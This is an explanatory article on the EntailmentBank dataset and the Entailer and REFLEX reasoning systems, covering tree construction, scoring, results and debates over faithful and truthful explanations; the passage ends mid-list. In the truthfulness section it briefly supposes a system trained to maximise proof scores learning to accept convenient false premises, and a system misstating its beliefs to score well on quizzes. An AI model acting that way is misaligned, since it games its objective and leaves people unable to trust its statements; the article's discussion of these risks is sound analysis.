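# EntailmentBank and Entailer: Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees

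## What is an entailment tree, and what did EntailmentBank contribute?

EntailmentBank is a dataset of 1,840 explanations for the answers to school science questions. Each explanation is an entailment tree, a diagram in which simple facts combine into intermediate conclusions, which combine in turn until they reach the answer. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen et al., 2021) introduced the dataset and EntailmentWriter, a language model that generates such trees. Part of the training data for the question-answering system in *Entailer* (2022) later came from EntailmentBank.

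Bhavana Dalvi of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Peter Jansen of the University of Arizona contributed equally to the 2021 paper. Its last author, Peter Clark, is a founding member of AI2 and leads its Aristo project, according to the institute's page *Peter Clark*. In 2016, GeekWire described Aristo as an effort to build a system that could answer standardized exams, starting with fourth-grade science, which helps explain the paper's choice of questions.

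### Why a list of supporting facts was not enough

Around 2021, systems that explained their answers usually gave a "rationale", a sentence or two of supporting evidence. That works when a document states the answer, because the reader only needs to see where. It works less well when the answer has to be inferred, because the reader still has to figure out how the sentences fit together and, if the answer is wrong, has no individual reasoning steps to check for the mistake.

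The available data had the same limitation. Chains of reasoning are hard to collect from crowdworkers, so most earlier datasets recorded which sentences supported an answer but not how they combined. HotpotQA and R4C, two collections of questions that need more than one fact, averaged 2.4 facts per explanation with no explicit order. eQASC offered single steps from two sentences to an answer. StrategyQA did record the order of its steps, but its explanations were short and coarse. The most similar dataset was WorldTree, a collection of detailed science explanations from Jansen's group. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) presented the first version and named the shortage of model explanations as a central barrier to training systems that explain themselves. The second version, presented in *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020), averaged 5.6 facts per explanation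 but still did not mark which facts combined to produce which conclusion, and EntailmentBank added that information.

Dalvi and colleagues also defined a good explanation narrowly, as a correct derivation, whether or not it is useful to a particular reader. For example, many trees in the dataset include the fact that Earth is a planet, which an adult would skip but the derivation needs.

### The parts of a tree

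One of the trees in Hugging Face's *entailment bank*, a public copy of the dataset, answers the question of what type of galaxy the Milky Way is. The answer is "spiral". Question and answer together become one declarative sentence, the *hypothesis*: the Milky Way is a kind of spiral galaxy. This is the *root* of the tree. At the other end are the *leaves*, the basic facts that the tree takes as given. Here there are four:

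- spiral is a kind of shape;
- people classify galaxies by shape;
- the Milky Way has a spiral shape;
- the Milky Way is a galaxy.

The first two leaves yield an *intermediate conclusion*, that the spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy. That conclusion and the remaining two leaves yield the hypothesis. The tree therefore has six nodes and two entailment steps. The statements combined in each step are its *premises*.

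Entailment is looser here than in formal logic. The annotators used the standard definition in language processing, under which premises entail a conclusion if a person would typically infer it from them. The *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*, written for an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, add that readers may use background knowledge, provided it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. The first step of the Milky Way tree relies on what readers already know about galaxies. Square is also a kind of shape, but nobody would conclude from the same pattern that the square galaxy is a type of galaxy. Later researchers disagreed about how loose a valid step can be.

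### How the annotators built the dataset

The questions come from ARC, AI2's collection of 7,787 grade-school multiple-choice science questions. Dalvi and colleagues picked 1,840 of them at random and kept only the correct answer to each. Most of the facts come from WorldTree V2.

Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, wrote the trees. They were told to make one inference per step, to start from simple facts and end with the hypothesis, and to be explicit enough to include, informally, everything a young child would need to know. For each question, a drag-and-drop tool showed the annotator a ranked pool of possibly relevant facts. Two classifiers had each scored the whole corpus, and a third model had ranked the top 20 facts from each. The annotator sorted the promising facts into categories, then built the tree upwards from the lowest leaves, writing each intermediate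 conclusion by hand and adding any missing facts. A different annotator then reviewed every step.

This took about 20 minutes per question and roughly 600 paid hours in total, which is why the dataset is small for the field. It contains 5,881 entailment steps, and the average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction still gives 6.6 and 2.7, which do not match the totals.) Half the trees have one or two steps, and the largest has 17. The team split the trees into 1,313 for training, 187 for development and 340 for testing.

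Dalvi and colleagues classified 100 random steps from the training trees by the kind of reasoning they require. The examples below are shortened.

| Type of inference | Share of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Reflective objects reflect light; a mirror is a reflective object; so a mirror reflects light |
| Inference from a rule | 33% | Species with similar traits may share an ancestor; rhinoceroses and horses have similar traits; so they may share one |
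| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | Animals need warmth as winter approaches; thick fur keeps in warmth; so thick fur can keep an animal warm as winter approaches |
| Class from properties | 4% | A compound is a chemical combination of two or more elements; sodium chloride combines two; so it is a compound |
| Property inheritance | 4% | Shells are usually hard; hard things can protect; so shells are usually hard for protection |
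| Sequential inference | 3% | Transcription takes information from DNA to RNA; translation follows, from RNA to proteins; so information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins |

Three-quarters of the steps thus replace a general term with a specific one or apply a stated rule, and both are close to textbook deduction. The rarer types are less strictly deductive. In the shell example, the premises support the claim that a shell can protect an animal, but the conclusion adds that protection is the purpose of the shell's hardness.

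### Three tasks and a model that writes trees as text

Dalvi and colleagues defined three tasks of increasing difficulty. In each, the model receives the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis, so it only has to explain the answer by returning a tree.

- **Task 1** supplies exactly the leaves of the gold tree, the human-written tree that serves as the standard. The model has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
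- **Task 2** mixes those leaves with distractors, irrelevant sentences that the model should ignore. The task definition specifies 15 to 20 of them.
- **Task 3** supplies the whole corpus, meaning WorldTree plus the general science facts that the annotators added.

EntailmentWriter is a version of T5, a text-to-text language model from Google, in its largest size of 11 billion parameters. Since T5 can only output a string of text, the team needed a way to flatten a tree into one. They adapted the method of ProofWriter, an earlier system from Clark's group that generated deductive proofs from rules in plain English. Every input sentence gets a label (sent1, sent2 and so on), the hypothesis gets the label "hypot", and each new intermediate conclusion gets a label of its own, followed by its wording. The paper's opening example concerns a volcanic eruption, and its tree looks like this as text:

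`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

The ampersand stands for "and" and the arrow for "entails". The steps run from left to right. Sentences 2 and 5 entail a new statement, that eruptions block sunlight, which together with sentence 4 entails the hypothesis. EntailmentWriter generates the entire string at once. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, call this single-shot generation, in contrast to stepwise systems, which generate one inference at a time, each based on the partial tree so far.

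The corpus for Task 3 is too large for T5's input, so the team reused the Task 2 model and gave it 25 sentences that a search component retrieved for each question.

### How a generated tree gets its score

A program compares each generated tree with the gold tree. It first matches their intermediate nodes by the leaves underneath them, because two people would word the same intermediate conclusion differently. It pairs each generated node with the gold node whose leaves overlap most, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of leaves the two nodes share divided by the number of distinct leaves under either. For example, a generated node with sentences 2 and 5 as its leaves and a gold node with sentences 2, 4 and 5 have a similarity of 2/3. A generated node that shares no leaves with any gold node is paired with a blank node and counts as wrong.

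The program then scores three aspects of the tree:

- **Leaves:** did the model use the right facts?
- **Steps:** does each step have exactly the same inputs as its gold counterpart?
- **Intermediates:** does each new conclusion mean roughly the same as the gold one? BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity between sentences, decides this. A score above 0.28 counts as a match, a threshold that the team set with the help of hand-labelled pairs.

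For each aspect, the program reports an F1 score, which gives partial credit. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of generated elements that are correct and R is the share of gold elements that the model recovered. The headline measure, "Overall AllCorrect", gives a tree 1 if all its leaves, steps and intermediates are correct and 0 otherwise.

All this assumes that the gold tree is the only valid one. This is roughly true for the first two tasks, because the input leaves little room for a different argument. For Task 3, the team removed the few sentences similar to the gold leaves from the corpus for each question, so that the model could not build an equally good tree from near-duplicates.

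### The results of 2021

These are the scores on the 340 test questions, from the updated version of the paper, in percent:

| Task | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediates (F1) | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct leaves given | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| 2: leaves plus distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 3: whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

Distractors hurt performance less than one might expect. The Task 2 model picked exactly the right set of leaves for nearly half the questions, and its step score was only ten points below that of the Task 1 model. When the sentences had to be found in the whole corpus, only about 10 of 340 trees were perfect. Much of that failure came from the search component that runs before EntailmentWriter, which found only 66.1% of the necessary sentences on average. Some trees also need facts about the situation in the question,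 such as a ball rolling down a hill, that the corpus does not contain.

The size of the model mattered little. T5-large, a much smaller version, produced 33.5% perfect trees on Task 1 and 20.9% on Task 2.

Larger trees were much harder to get right. On Task 2, 79.3% of the one-step trees were perfect, compared with 17.9% of the two-step trees and none of the 51 trees with six or more steps. About 69 of the 87 perfect trees had a single step, and only 3 of the 169 questions with three or more steps got a perfect tree. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusions, so the model only has to pick the right facts and connect them to the hypothesis. The overall figure of 25.6% therefore mostly measures fact selection and gives little evidence of multistep reasoning.

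Part of this decline comes from the metric, since a larger tree can differ from the gold tree in more ways without being wrong. But the model also got worse at choosing facts as trees grew. For trees of six or more steps, it selected exactly the right leaves only 5.9% of the time, which differences in arrangement cannot explain.

### Valid trees that score zero

Suppose the gold tree goes from three facts straight to the hypothesis, while the model combines the first two facts into an intermediate conclusion and then adds the third. Both trees are valid, and the model's tree scores 100% on leaves because it uses the same facts. But it scores 0% on steps, because neither of its steps has the same inputs as the single gold step, so it counts as a failure overall. Dalvi and colleagues give a larger example, about a chocolate bar that changes shape as it melts in the sun, in which the model arranged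 all the right leaves in a different but valid way and also scored zero on steps.

To estimate how often this happens, the team rated 50 random Task 1 trees by hand and judged 58% of them fully correct, against 35.3% under the automatic measure. The direction of the gap is convincing because examples are easy to construct, but its size is less certain. With 50 trees, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and the raters were assessing their own system.

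### Where the model went wrong

The team also examined 50 imperfect trees from the development set. In about half of them, the model had missed a leaf or chosen a wrong one. In one example, the model had to explain that mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide because it helps them find food. It left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, without which nothing connects animals to food. About a quarter of the trees were valid, but the metric had marked them down.

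In roughly another fifth, the leaves were correct but the reasoning was flawed. One question asks whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the correct answer is no. The model took the facts that one person is in the dark room and another is looking into it, and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside, even though its input included the correct answer. The few remaining errors included trees with intermediate conclusions that no later step used.

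A separate check of 100 individual steps, all from imperfect trees, found 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. In 41% of the faulty steps, the conclusion just repeated a premise, probably because many conclusions in the training data share most of their words with a premise. In another 47%, the conclusion did not follow from the step's premises, and the model had relied on information from elsewhere in its input. Dalvi and colleagues suggested generating trees one step at a time and adding a module to check each step. Yang and colleagues were among those who later built systems of this kind.

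### Tests outside the dataset

Two small experiments tested whether the skill carries over to other material. In the first, the Task 2 model ran without further training on eQASC, the dataset of single-step explanations, with ten retrieved sentences per question. It matched a listed explanation perfectly in 26% of cases, which shows some transfer but is well below the 79.3% it reached on one-step trees in EntailmentBank. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because eQASC does not list every valid explanation and the model may have lost credit for good ones.

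For the second experiment, the team trained a version that receives only a question and answer and has to generate all the facts itself. They ran it on Challenge300, a set of 300 questions on varied subjects, and judged a sample of the trees by hand. About 35% were valid and had real content. Of the rest, about a quarter were valid but did little more than repeat the question and answer. One of the better trees explains why cheese will not melt in the fridge: things in a cold place stay cold and a refrigerator cools things, so the cheese will stay cold, and cold objects do not melt at cold temperatures.

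The team also cut the trees into single steps and trained a model to explain one conclusion at a time. A user could then ask the model to explain any of the premises in turn. However, a model that generates its own facts can generate false ones, and EntailmentWriter does not check for this. Dalvi and colleagues proposed running generated facts through a separate verification system. *Entailer* kept the one-step generation and had the model itself score whether each premise is true.

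## How does Entailer derive an answer from a model's own beliefs?

Unlike EntailmentWriter, which is given the correct answer, Entailer has to find the answer as well as explain it. It tries to build an explanation for every option and picks the one whose explanation scores best. The model writes the premises itself, because it has no corpus of facts to draw on, and then checks whether it believes them. A statement counts as a *belief* if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. Oyvind Tafjord, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark, who had all worked on EntailmentBank, presented the system in *Entailer* in December 2022.

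### One model with three functions

Entailer uses a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, the same size as EntailmentWriter. A control program calls this model in three ways:

- Given a hypothesis, the model writes a set of premises that may entail it.
- Given a single statement, it returns a *direct score* from 0 to 1 for how true it judges the statement to be.
- Given premises and a conclusion, it returns an *entailment score* from 0 to 1 for whether the conclusion follows, whether or not the premises are true.

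The direct score and the entailment score both come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the outputs "true" and "false". For example, for the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the model generated the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It gave the first premise a direct score of 0.995 and the inference an entailment score of 0.998.

### The algorithm, step by step

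1. A separate model turns each answer option into a hypothesis. If the question is whether the sky is blue or yellow, the hypotheses are "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow".
2. For each hypothesis, Entailer generates several alternative sets of premises. In the best-performing setup it generates six, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. It scores every premise and every inference, and discards a set if any of these scores is below 0.5.
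4. It multiplies the scores within each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It treats each premise in that set as a new hypothesis and looks for premises that would support it. This continues down to a depth limit, which was one or three levels in the experiments. Below the top level, Entailer generates only one set per statement.
6. When every option has a tree, Entailer chooses the option with the highest proof score.

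The *proof score* of a statement with premises p1 to pn is

`proof score = s(p1) × s(p2) × ... × s(pn) × e`

where s is the score of a premise and e is the entailment score of the step. At first, s is just the premise's direct score. If Entailer later finds a proof of that premise with a higher score, the higher score replaces the direct one, and the improvement carries up the tree to the root.

A premise must pass two tests before it gets a proof of its own. First, the entailment score of the proposed step must be higher than the premise's direct score. A proof's score is the entailment score multiplied by the scores of the step's own premises, and no score exceeds 1, so a step that fails this test cannot beat the direct score and Entailer stops searching. Second, the finished proof must score higher than the premise's direct score. Otherwise Entailer discards the proof and the premise stays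 a leaf. While the leaves of an EntailmentBank tree are mostly facts from a corpus, those of an Entailer tree are statements for which Entailer found no proof that beat the direct score, or at which it reached the depth limit.

Entailer applies the 0.5 filter before it searches for deeper proofs, so it discards a premise with a direct score of 0.4 even if the model could have proved it from statements it accepts.

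The root is an exception to both tests. Entailer always builds at least one step for each answer hypothesis it can support, and uses the proof score even when the direct score is higher. Without this rule, the system could return a confident answer with no explanation. The rule also lets a proof override the model's direct score. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) reused the Entailer model and found that it rejected the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle, even though it accepted that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice will result in a puddle, and that the conclusion follows from them.

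### A worked example

One of the two datasets on which the team tested Entailer is OpenBookQA (OBQA). Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, introduced it and used the question in their title to illustrate how a science fact combines with common knowledge. Entailer was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. *Entailer* does not report the scores, so these are illustrative:

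| Item | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Premise: a suit of armor is made of metal | 0.99 |
| Premise: metals conduct electricity | 0.98 |
| Inference from both to the conclusion | 0.95 |

The proof score is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. If the conclusion is an answer hypothesis, its final score is 0.92 regardless of its direct score, and Entailer compares this with the proof scores of the other options.

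Suppose the same conclusion is a premise lower in a tree. If its direct score is 0.80, the proof's score of 0.92 replaces it. If its direct score is 0.95, the step fails the first test because the entailment score is no higher, so the premise stays a leaf. If its direct score is 0.93, the step passes the first test but fails the second, unless deeper proofs raise the scores of the step's premises.

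The method helps most in cases like this one, where the model is less certain of the conclusion than of the premises. It helps less with simple facts, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System. The model is already confident of this, so deriving it from the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass adds little.

Multiplication also penalises long arguments. If every premise and the inference score 0.95, a step with two premises has a proof score of 0.86 and a step with four has 0.77. Deeper proofs also score lower, since each step multiplies in another entailment score. This is reasonable because a longer argument has more places where it can go wrong, but it also means that an explanation scores lower for stating an assumption that a shorter one leaves out. The EntailmentBank annotators, by contrast, were told to include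 everything a young child would need to know.

The formula treats the scores as independent probabilities, which they probably aren't. Kassner and colleagues found that the raw scores tend to be skewed towards 0 or 1 and rescaled them before use, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99% chance of being true. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) describes a later backward-chaining system that instead scores a proof by its weakest step. Under a similar rule, the armor proof would score 0.95, and adding a third premise at 0.98 would not lower it.

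### Why the model needed bad examples

The training data started with EntailmentBank. The team split the trees for its 1,313 training questions into 4,175 single steps, with about 9,000 premises. All of these are valid steps from true premises. A model can learn from them how to write premises but not how to reject false ones, because it could get every example right by always answering "true".

To get negative examples, the team trained an early version of Entailer on the positive data alone, then had it write a one-step proof for each of the three wrong answers to every training question. The model produced proofs even for absurd claims, such as that a rabbit has six legs, which it derived from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The team dropped the few proofs with more than two premises and collected crowdworkers' judgments on 3,673 of the rest.

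The workers judged the premises and the inference separately. For the inference, they assumed the premises were true and decided whether the conclusion followed. The rabbit proof, for example, has a false premise but a valid inference. Such judgments teach the model to keep the direct score separate from the entailment score. Three workers rated each proof, and three more rated cases without a majority. This produced 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled inferences.

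The instructions said that a premise only had to be "generally true", in a commonsense way, to count as true, which probably affected what the model learned to accept. This standard is sensible for everyday statements, but it allows a general rule to count as true even when the case in question is an exception.

After training, the team froze the model and tested it without any further training on the new datasets.

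### Accuracy with and without proofs

OBQA has four options per question and 500 test questions. Crowdworkers wrote the questions by combining an elementary science fact with a piece of common knowledge, and human accuracy is close to 92%. The second dataset, introduced in *QuaRTz* (2019), has two options per question and tests qualitative relationships, such as that larger cars cause more pollution. QuaRTz pairs each question with a sentence stating the relationship, but the team gave Entailer no supporting text at test time, so the model had to supply the relationship itself. The 557 QuaRTz questions came from the dataset's training set, to match the split used for TeachMe, a related system described in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022). Entailer had not trained on QuaRTz, so using training questions gave it no advantage.

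For comparison, the team had the same model answer directly, by choosing the hypothesis with the highest direct score. These are the results in percent:

| Method | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 |
| Direct answers | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Entailer, best setup | 75.2 | 75.4 |

Answering through proofs therefore left the model's accuracy about the same. The gap on QuaRTz is about seven questions and is not statistically significant. When Kassner and colleagues measured direct answering again, they got 74.0% on the OBQA test set and 80.2% on the 784 questions of the original QuaRTz test set, so a difference of one or two points between runs or question sets means little.

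Allowing up to three levels of proof instead of one did not change accuracy significantly, although 338 of the 500 OBQA proofs then had more than one level. Generating six sets of premises for the root instead of one helped slightly. The team also tried choosing whichever answer, direct or proof-based, had the higher confidence. This brought no significant gain, and for 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions the chosen answer was no longer the one with the best proof.

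The comparison is fair in that both methods use the same model and training data. But it shows only that proofs do as well as this model's direct answers, and stronger direct answers were available. *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw* (Tafjord and Clark, 2021) reported 88.4% on OBQA's development set for a model of the same size. That model had the considerable advantages of training on OBQA and receiving retrieved sentences with each question. Still, given the 13-point gap, choosing Entailer for its explanations could mean giving up accuracy compared with the best system of that size.

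Entailer's training data also probably included some of the facts relevant to OBQA. Mihaylov and colleagues took OBQA's core science facts from WorldTree, and a later version of WorldTree supplied most of the facts in EntailmentBank. This overlap would help both methods, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how Entailer would do in an unrelated field.

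### What the human study measured

To judge the quality of Entailer's explanations, the team compared them with those of Macaw, AI2's earlier question-answering system. Six annotators from the institute, aged 20 to 60, rated 100 pairs of explanations. Each pair explained the correct answer to a different question from OBQA's development set, and each Entailer proof had one step. The annotators saw the explanations in random order and did not know that they came from different systems.

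They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%. They marked about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct and only one as incorrect. They were unsure about nearly all the rest, which were mostly vague.

For example, both systems generated explanations of why a penny could serve as an electrical conductor. Macaw's explanation was only that metal conducts electricity. Entailer's was that a penny is made of copper and that copper is a conductor, which connects the penny to the conclusion.

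Macaw was an easy system to beat on this measure, however. Tafjord and Clark had trained it on relevant facts in shuffled order, and they noted that its explanations "are not full chains of reasoning". The study therefore compared a system trained to write complete inferences with one that was not. A version of Entailer without the checks would have been a more informative baseline. The team left it out, arguing that it would necessarily be worse because the checks remove bad premises and inferences. That is plausible, but measuring the difference would have shown how much the checks contribute beyond the training on EntailmentBank.

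All the explanations in the study supported correct answers, so it cannot show whether a reader would notice when Entailer's explanation supports a wrong answer, which is when an explanation is most useful. Each explanation had only one step, so the study doesn't measure the quality of the multistep trees that Entailer usually builds when the depth limit allows. If each step had a 70% chance of being clear, independently of the others, all the steps of a three-step tree would be clear only about a third of the time. The annotators also worked at the institute that built both systems, and people outside it might have rated the explanations differently.

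### Where the proofs go wrong

The overall accuracy on OBQA was the same with and without proofs, but the two methods often got different questions right. On 51 of the 500 questions, Entailer chose a wrong answer and direct answering a correct one. Proofs must have corrected the direct answer about as often, or the totals would differ. The team classified the 51 failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
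|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together, because a desert has little water and plants grow closer together to conserve water as it decreases |
| Near-tautology | 20% | Speaking with a witness is a way to collect data, because interviewing a witness is one and involves speaking with them |
| Invalid inference | 10% | New leaves begin to grow during fall, because old leaves begin to fall then and new leaves begin to grow |
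| Unsound inference to a cause or means | 9% | Cooking food requires building a fire, because cooking requires heating the food and fire can heat things |
| Overlooked exception | 8% | Seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit |
| Fault in the dataset | 20% | The question is ambiguous, for instance about whether "animal" includes humans, or has several valid answers |

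The four kinds of faulty reasoning add up to 47%. (The witness example comes from a proof of a correct answer, because the paper describes near-tautologies only by their general form.)

One weakness of the scoring is that it does not penalise a premise that repeats the hypothesis in other words. The direct score of such a premise will be close to that of the hypothesis, and the entailment score will be close to 1 because a statement entails itself. The proof score then adds almost no information to the direct score of the hypothesis. Similarly, EntailmentWriter produced many faulty steps whose conclusions just repeated a premise.

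Both premises in the strawberry example would meet the training data's "generally true" standard, since seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry counts as a fruit in everyday speech. But a strawberry's seeds are on the outside, and neither premise mentions this exception.

These percentages cover only the questions that direct answers got right and proofs got wrong. Entailer got about 124 of the 500 questions wrong, and the team did not classify the 73 or so that both methods missed. False beliefs may well be more common among those, because a false belief about the subject can mislead both methods, while a faulty inference affects only the proof.

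### The cost of searching for proofs

For every answer option, Entailer has the model write premises for each candidate step, then score each premise and the inference. With six sets of premises at the root, a four-option question took about 80 seconds on a 48 GB GPU when proofs had one level, and about 360 seconds when they had up to three. At the slower speed, the 500 OBQA test questions would take about 50 hours on one GPU. The deeper search produced longer explanations but did not significantly improve accuracy.

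## In what sense are Entailer's explanations faithful and truthful?

*Entailer*, whose full title includes the phrase "faithful and truthful chains of reasoning", calls an explanation *faithful* if the answer follows from it and *truthful* if the model itself accepts the statements in it. The team wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier system had produced multistep explanations with both properties.

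### The case for both claims

Entailer chooses its answer by comparing proofs and returning the answer with the best one, so the proof it gives as an explanation is the reason it chose that answer. Many other systems produce an answer first and then write an explanation, which may be convincing even if it had nothing to do with the choice.

The suit-of-armor example shows that the proof affects the outcome. With the illustrative scores used earlier, the proof scored 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. If the model had scored the premise that metals conduct electricity at 0.10 instead of 0.98, Entailer would have discarded the proof because the premise fell below the 0.5 threshold. At 0.60 the premise would pass, but the proof would score only 0.56, and Entailer would choose a rival option with a proof at 0.70. The search might still find another good proof that armor conducts electricity,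 in which case the answer would stay the same but the displayed explanation would change.

The argument that Entailer's explanations are truthful rests on its check of each premise. A language model can easily generate a statement that it would score as false when queried, so Entailer queries the model about each premise and drops any with a direct score below 0.5.

Faithfulness is no longer guaranteed when direct scores can also decide the answer. Suppose option A has a proof score of 0.80 and a direct score of 0.60, while option B has 0.55 and 0.95. Entailer picks A, but the combined method, which takes the answer with the highest score of either kind, picks B. It could still display B's proof, even though B won because of its direct score. In the team's experiments, the combined method chose an answer without the best proof for roughly one question in six or seven. Direct scores probably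 decided more answers than that, since a high direct score can also select an answer that happens to have the best proof.

### What the tree leaves unexplained

Every score in the tree comes from an opaque neural network. A reader can see that the armor answer won partly because "metals conduct electricity" scored 0.98, but not why that premise got that score. The tree also doesn't explain why the model generated these premises and not others.

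Researchers often use "faithful" in a more demanding sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast it with a *plausible* explanation, one that people find convincing. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

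Whether Entailer meets this definition depends on what counts as the model. The tree accurately represents the final stage of the whole system, in which a program multiplies scores and compares the results, but it shows only the outputs of the network inside that system, not how the network computes them. Kassner and colleagues make this distinction explicitly for their own system, which uses the same network. They claim that the overall system is faithful but make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. *Entailer* is less careful, and its phrase "window into the model's internal beliefs" suggests more than the method shows.

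Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a system's explanations just because of its design. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on that view. The Entailer paper's claim that its explanations are faithful "by definition" also relies on the system's design. The claim holds for how Entailer selects an answer, which anyone can confirm by reading the algorithm, but the same argument does not extend to the scores. The human study doesn't show that the scores are faithful either, because human ratings measure plausibility. The annotators found most of Entailer's conclusions clear, but they could not tell how the network had scored them.

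Another common test is whether similar inputs with similar answers get similar explanations. Entailer could fail this test even on an identical question, because it samples premises with considerable randomness, so two runs may reach the same answer through different trees. Each tree would correctly record its own run, but neither would be *the* reason the network favours that answer.

A related standard asks that reasoning be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. Entailer's trees are mostly legible, and they are causally responsible for the selection. They are not complete:

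- A proof wins only by beating the proofs of the other options, so the reason for the choice includes those proofs as well. This gap is easy to close, because Entailer builds them anyway and could display them.
- An entailment score can depend on background knowledge that no premise states, since the definition of entailment allows some.
- A premise that nearly repeats the hypothesis gives no reason for it, so such a tree is little more than a direct answer.

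Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfectly faithful explanations a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree. By that standard, Entailer improves on an explanation written after the fact, because its selection step is fully open to inspection. The improvement is smallest for one-step trees, where the outcome depends entirely on the network's judgments of two or three sentences.

### Truthful or honest?

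Outside *Entailer*, "truthful" usually means that a system's statements are true of the world, not that they match its beliefs. In *Truthful and honest AI*, written for a 2021 call for proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, Owain Evans calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest if it says so, but truthful and dishonest if it says the Earth is round to do well on science quizzes.

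Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, state these definitions formally and add a third property, being *undeluded*. Entailer can fall short of all three:

| Property | Condition for every statement S | How Entailer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | If the system states S, then S is true | It answers that plants in a desert grow closer together |
| Honest | If the system states S, then it believes S | It gives an answer that the model rejects when asked directly |
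| Undeluded | If the system believes S, then S is true | It accepts that plants grow closer together to conserve water |

In this scheme, a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Entailer's "truthful" is close to the scheme's "honest" and doesn't imply that the system is undeluded. The proof about desert plants, for example, was truthful in Entailer's sense.

Even the truthfulness of Entailer's explanations is incomplete, because a proof can override the model's direct score for an answer hypothesis. The answer is therefore the one statement in the tree that the model need not score as true when queried directly.

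Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness over honesty as a standard for AI systems because outsiders can check a statement against the world without determining what the system believes. Their second reason is that a system rewarded for both honesty and some useful falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Entailer had little incentive to do this because it learned from labelled statements and was then frozen. But if developers trained a similar system to maximise the proof scores of desired answers, it could learn to accept whatever premises those answers needed.

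### Is answering "yes" enough for belief?

These claims depend on what it means for a language model to believe something. *Entailer* starts from the common philosophical view that an agent believes a statement if it acts as if the statement were true. For a language model, it simplifies this to answering "yes" when asked if the statement is true. The paper acknowledges that a stricter definition could, for example, also require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases and implications of the statement.

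Evans and colleagues expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to meet two conditions. The ascribed beliefs should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Entailer meets the first condition reasonably well, at least within its own narrow task. It uses accepted statements in proofs and discards rejected ones, so the scores determine how it acts. The second condition is untested, since Entailer's developers examined only the network's outputs.

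The training data raises a further doubt, because Entailer learned its direct scores from premises that people had written as true or labelled as true or false. A high score may therefore mean that the model predicts an annotator would mark the statement as "generally true". Evans asks whether GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, knows that the answer to a question is "yes" if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". For Entailer, predicting annotators' labels and judging the truth lead to the same score when the annotators are right, so the distinction matters little in practice. The scores differ where annotators share a misconception or accept a rule that has exceptions.

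The check is also not fully independent, because the same network writes the premises and scores them. A misconception that leads it to generate a false premise is likely to lead it to accept that premise too. Self-checking can therefore catch occasional generation errors, but it is poor protection against false statements in which the model has high confidence.

Contradictions are a more direct problem, because if a model says "yes" to both a statement and its negation, it believes both according to the test. Evans's definition of honesty rules out such answers, since a listener should be able to infer that an honest system will not say the opposite later in the conversation. *Entailer* acknowledges that the model may accept contradictory statements and that the system does nothing about it.

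### REFLEX and the repair of contradictions

Clark's group had already worked on this problem in BeliefBank, a 2021 system that used a constraint solver to resolve conflicts between a model's beliefs. People had to supply the rules connecting those beliefs. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues presented in 2023, has the model generate the rules itself.

It works in four stages:

1. REFLEX starts from all the answer options and uses the Entailer model to generate supporting premises, then premises for those premises, up to a depth limit. It keeps statements that the model rejects as well as those it accepts.
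2. It adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. Another rule requires at least one answer option to be true and discourages more than one.
3. The model labels every statement true or false with a confidence, and assigns a confidence to every inference. The result is a *belief graph*, with more than 350 nodes per question on average.
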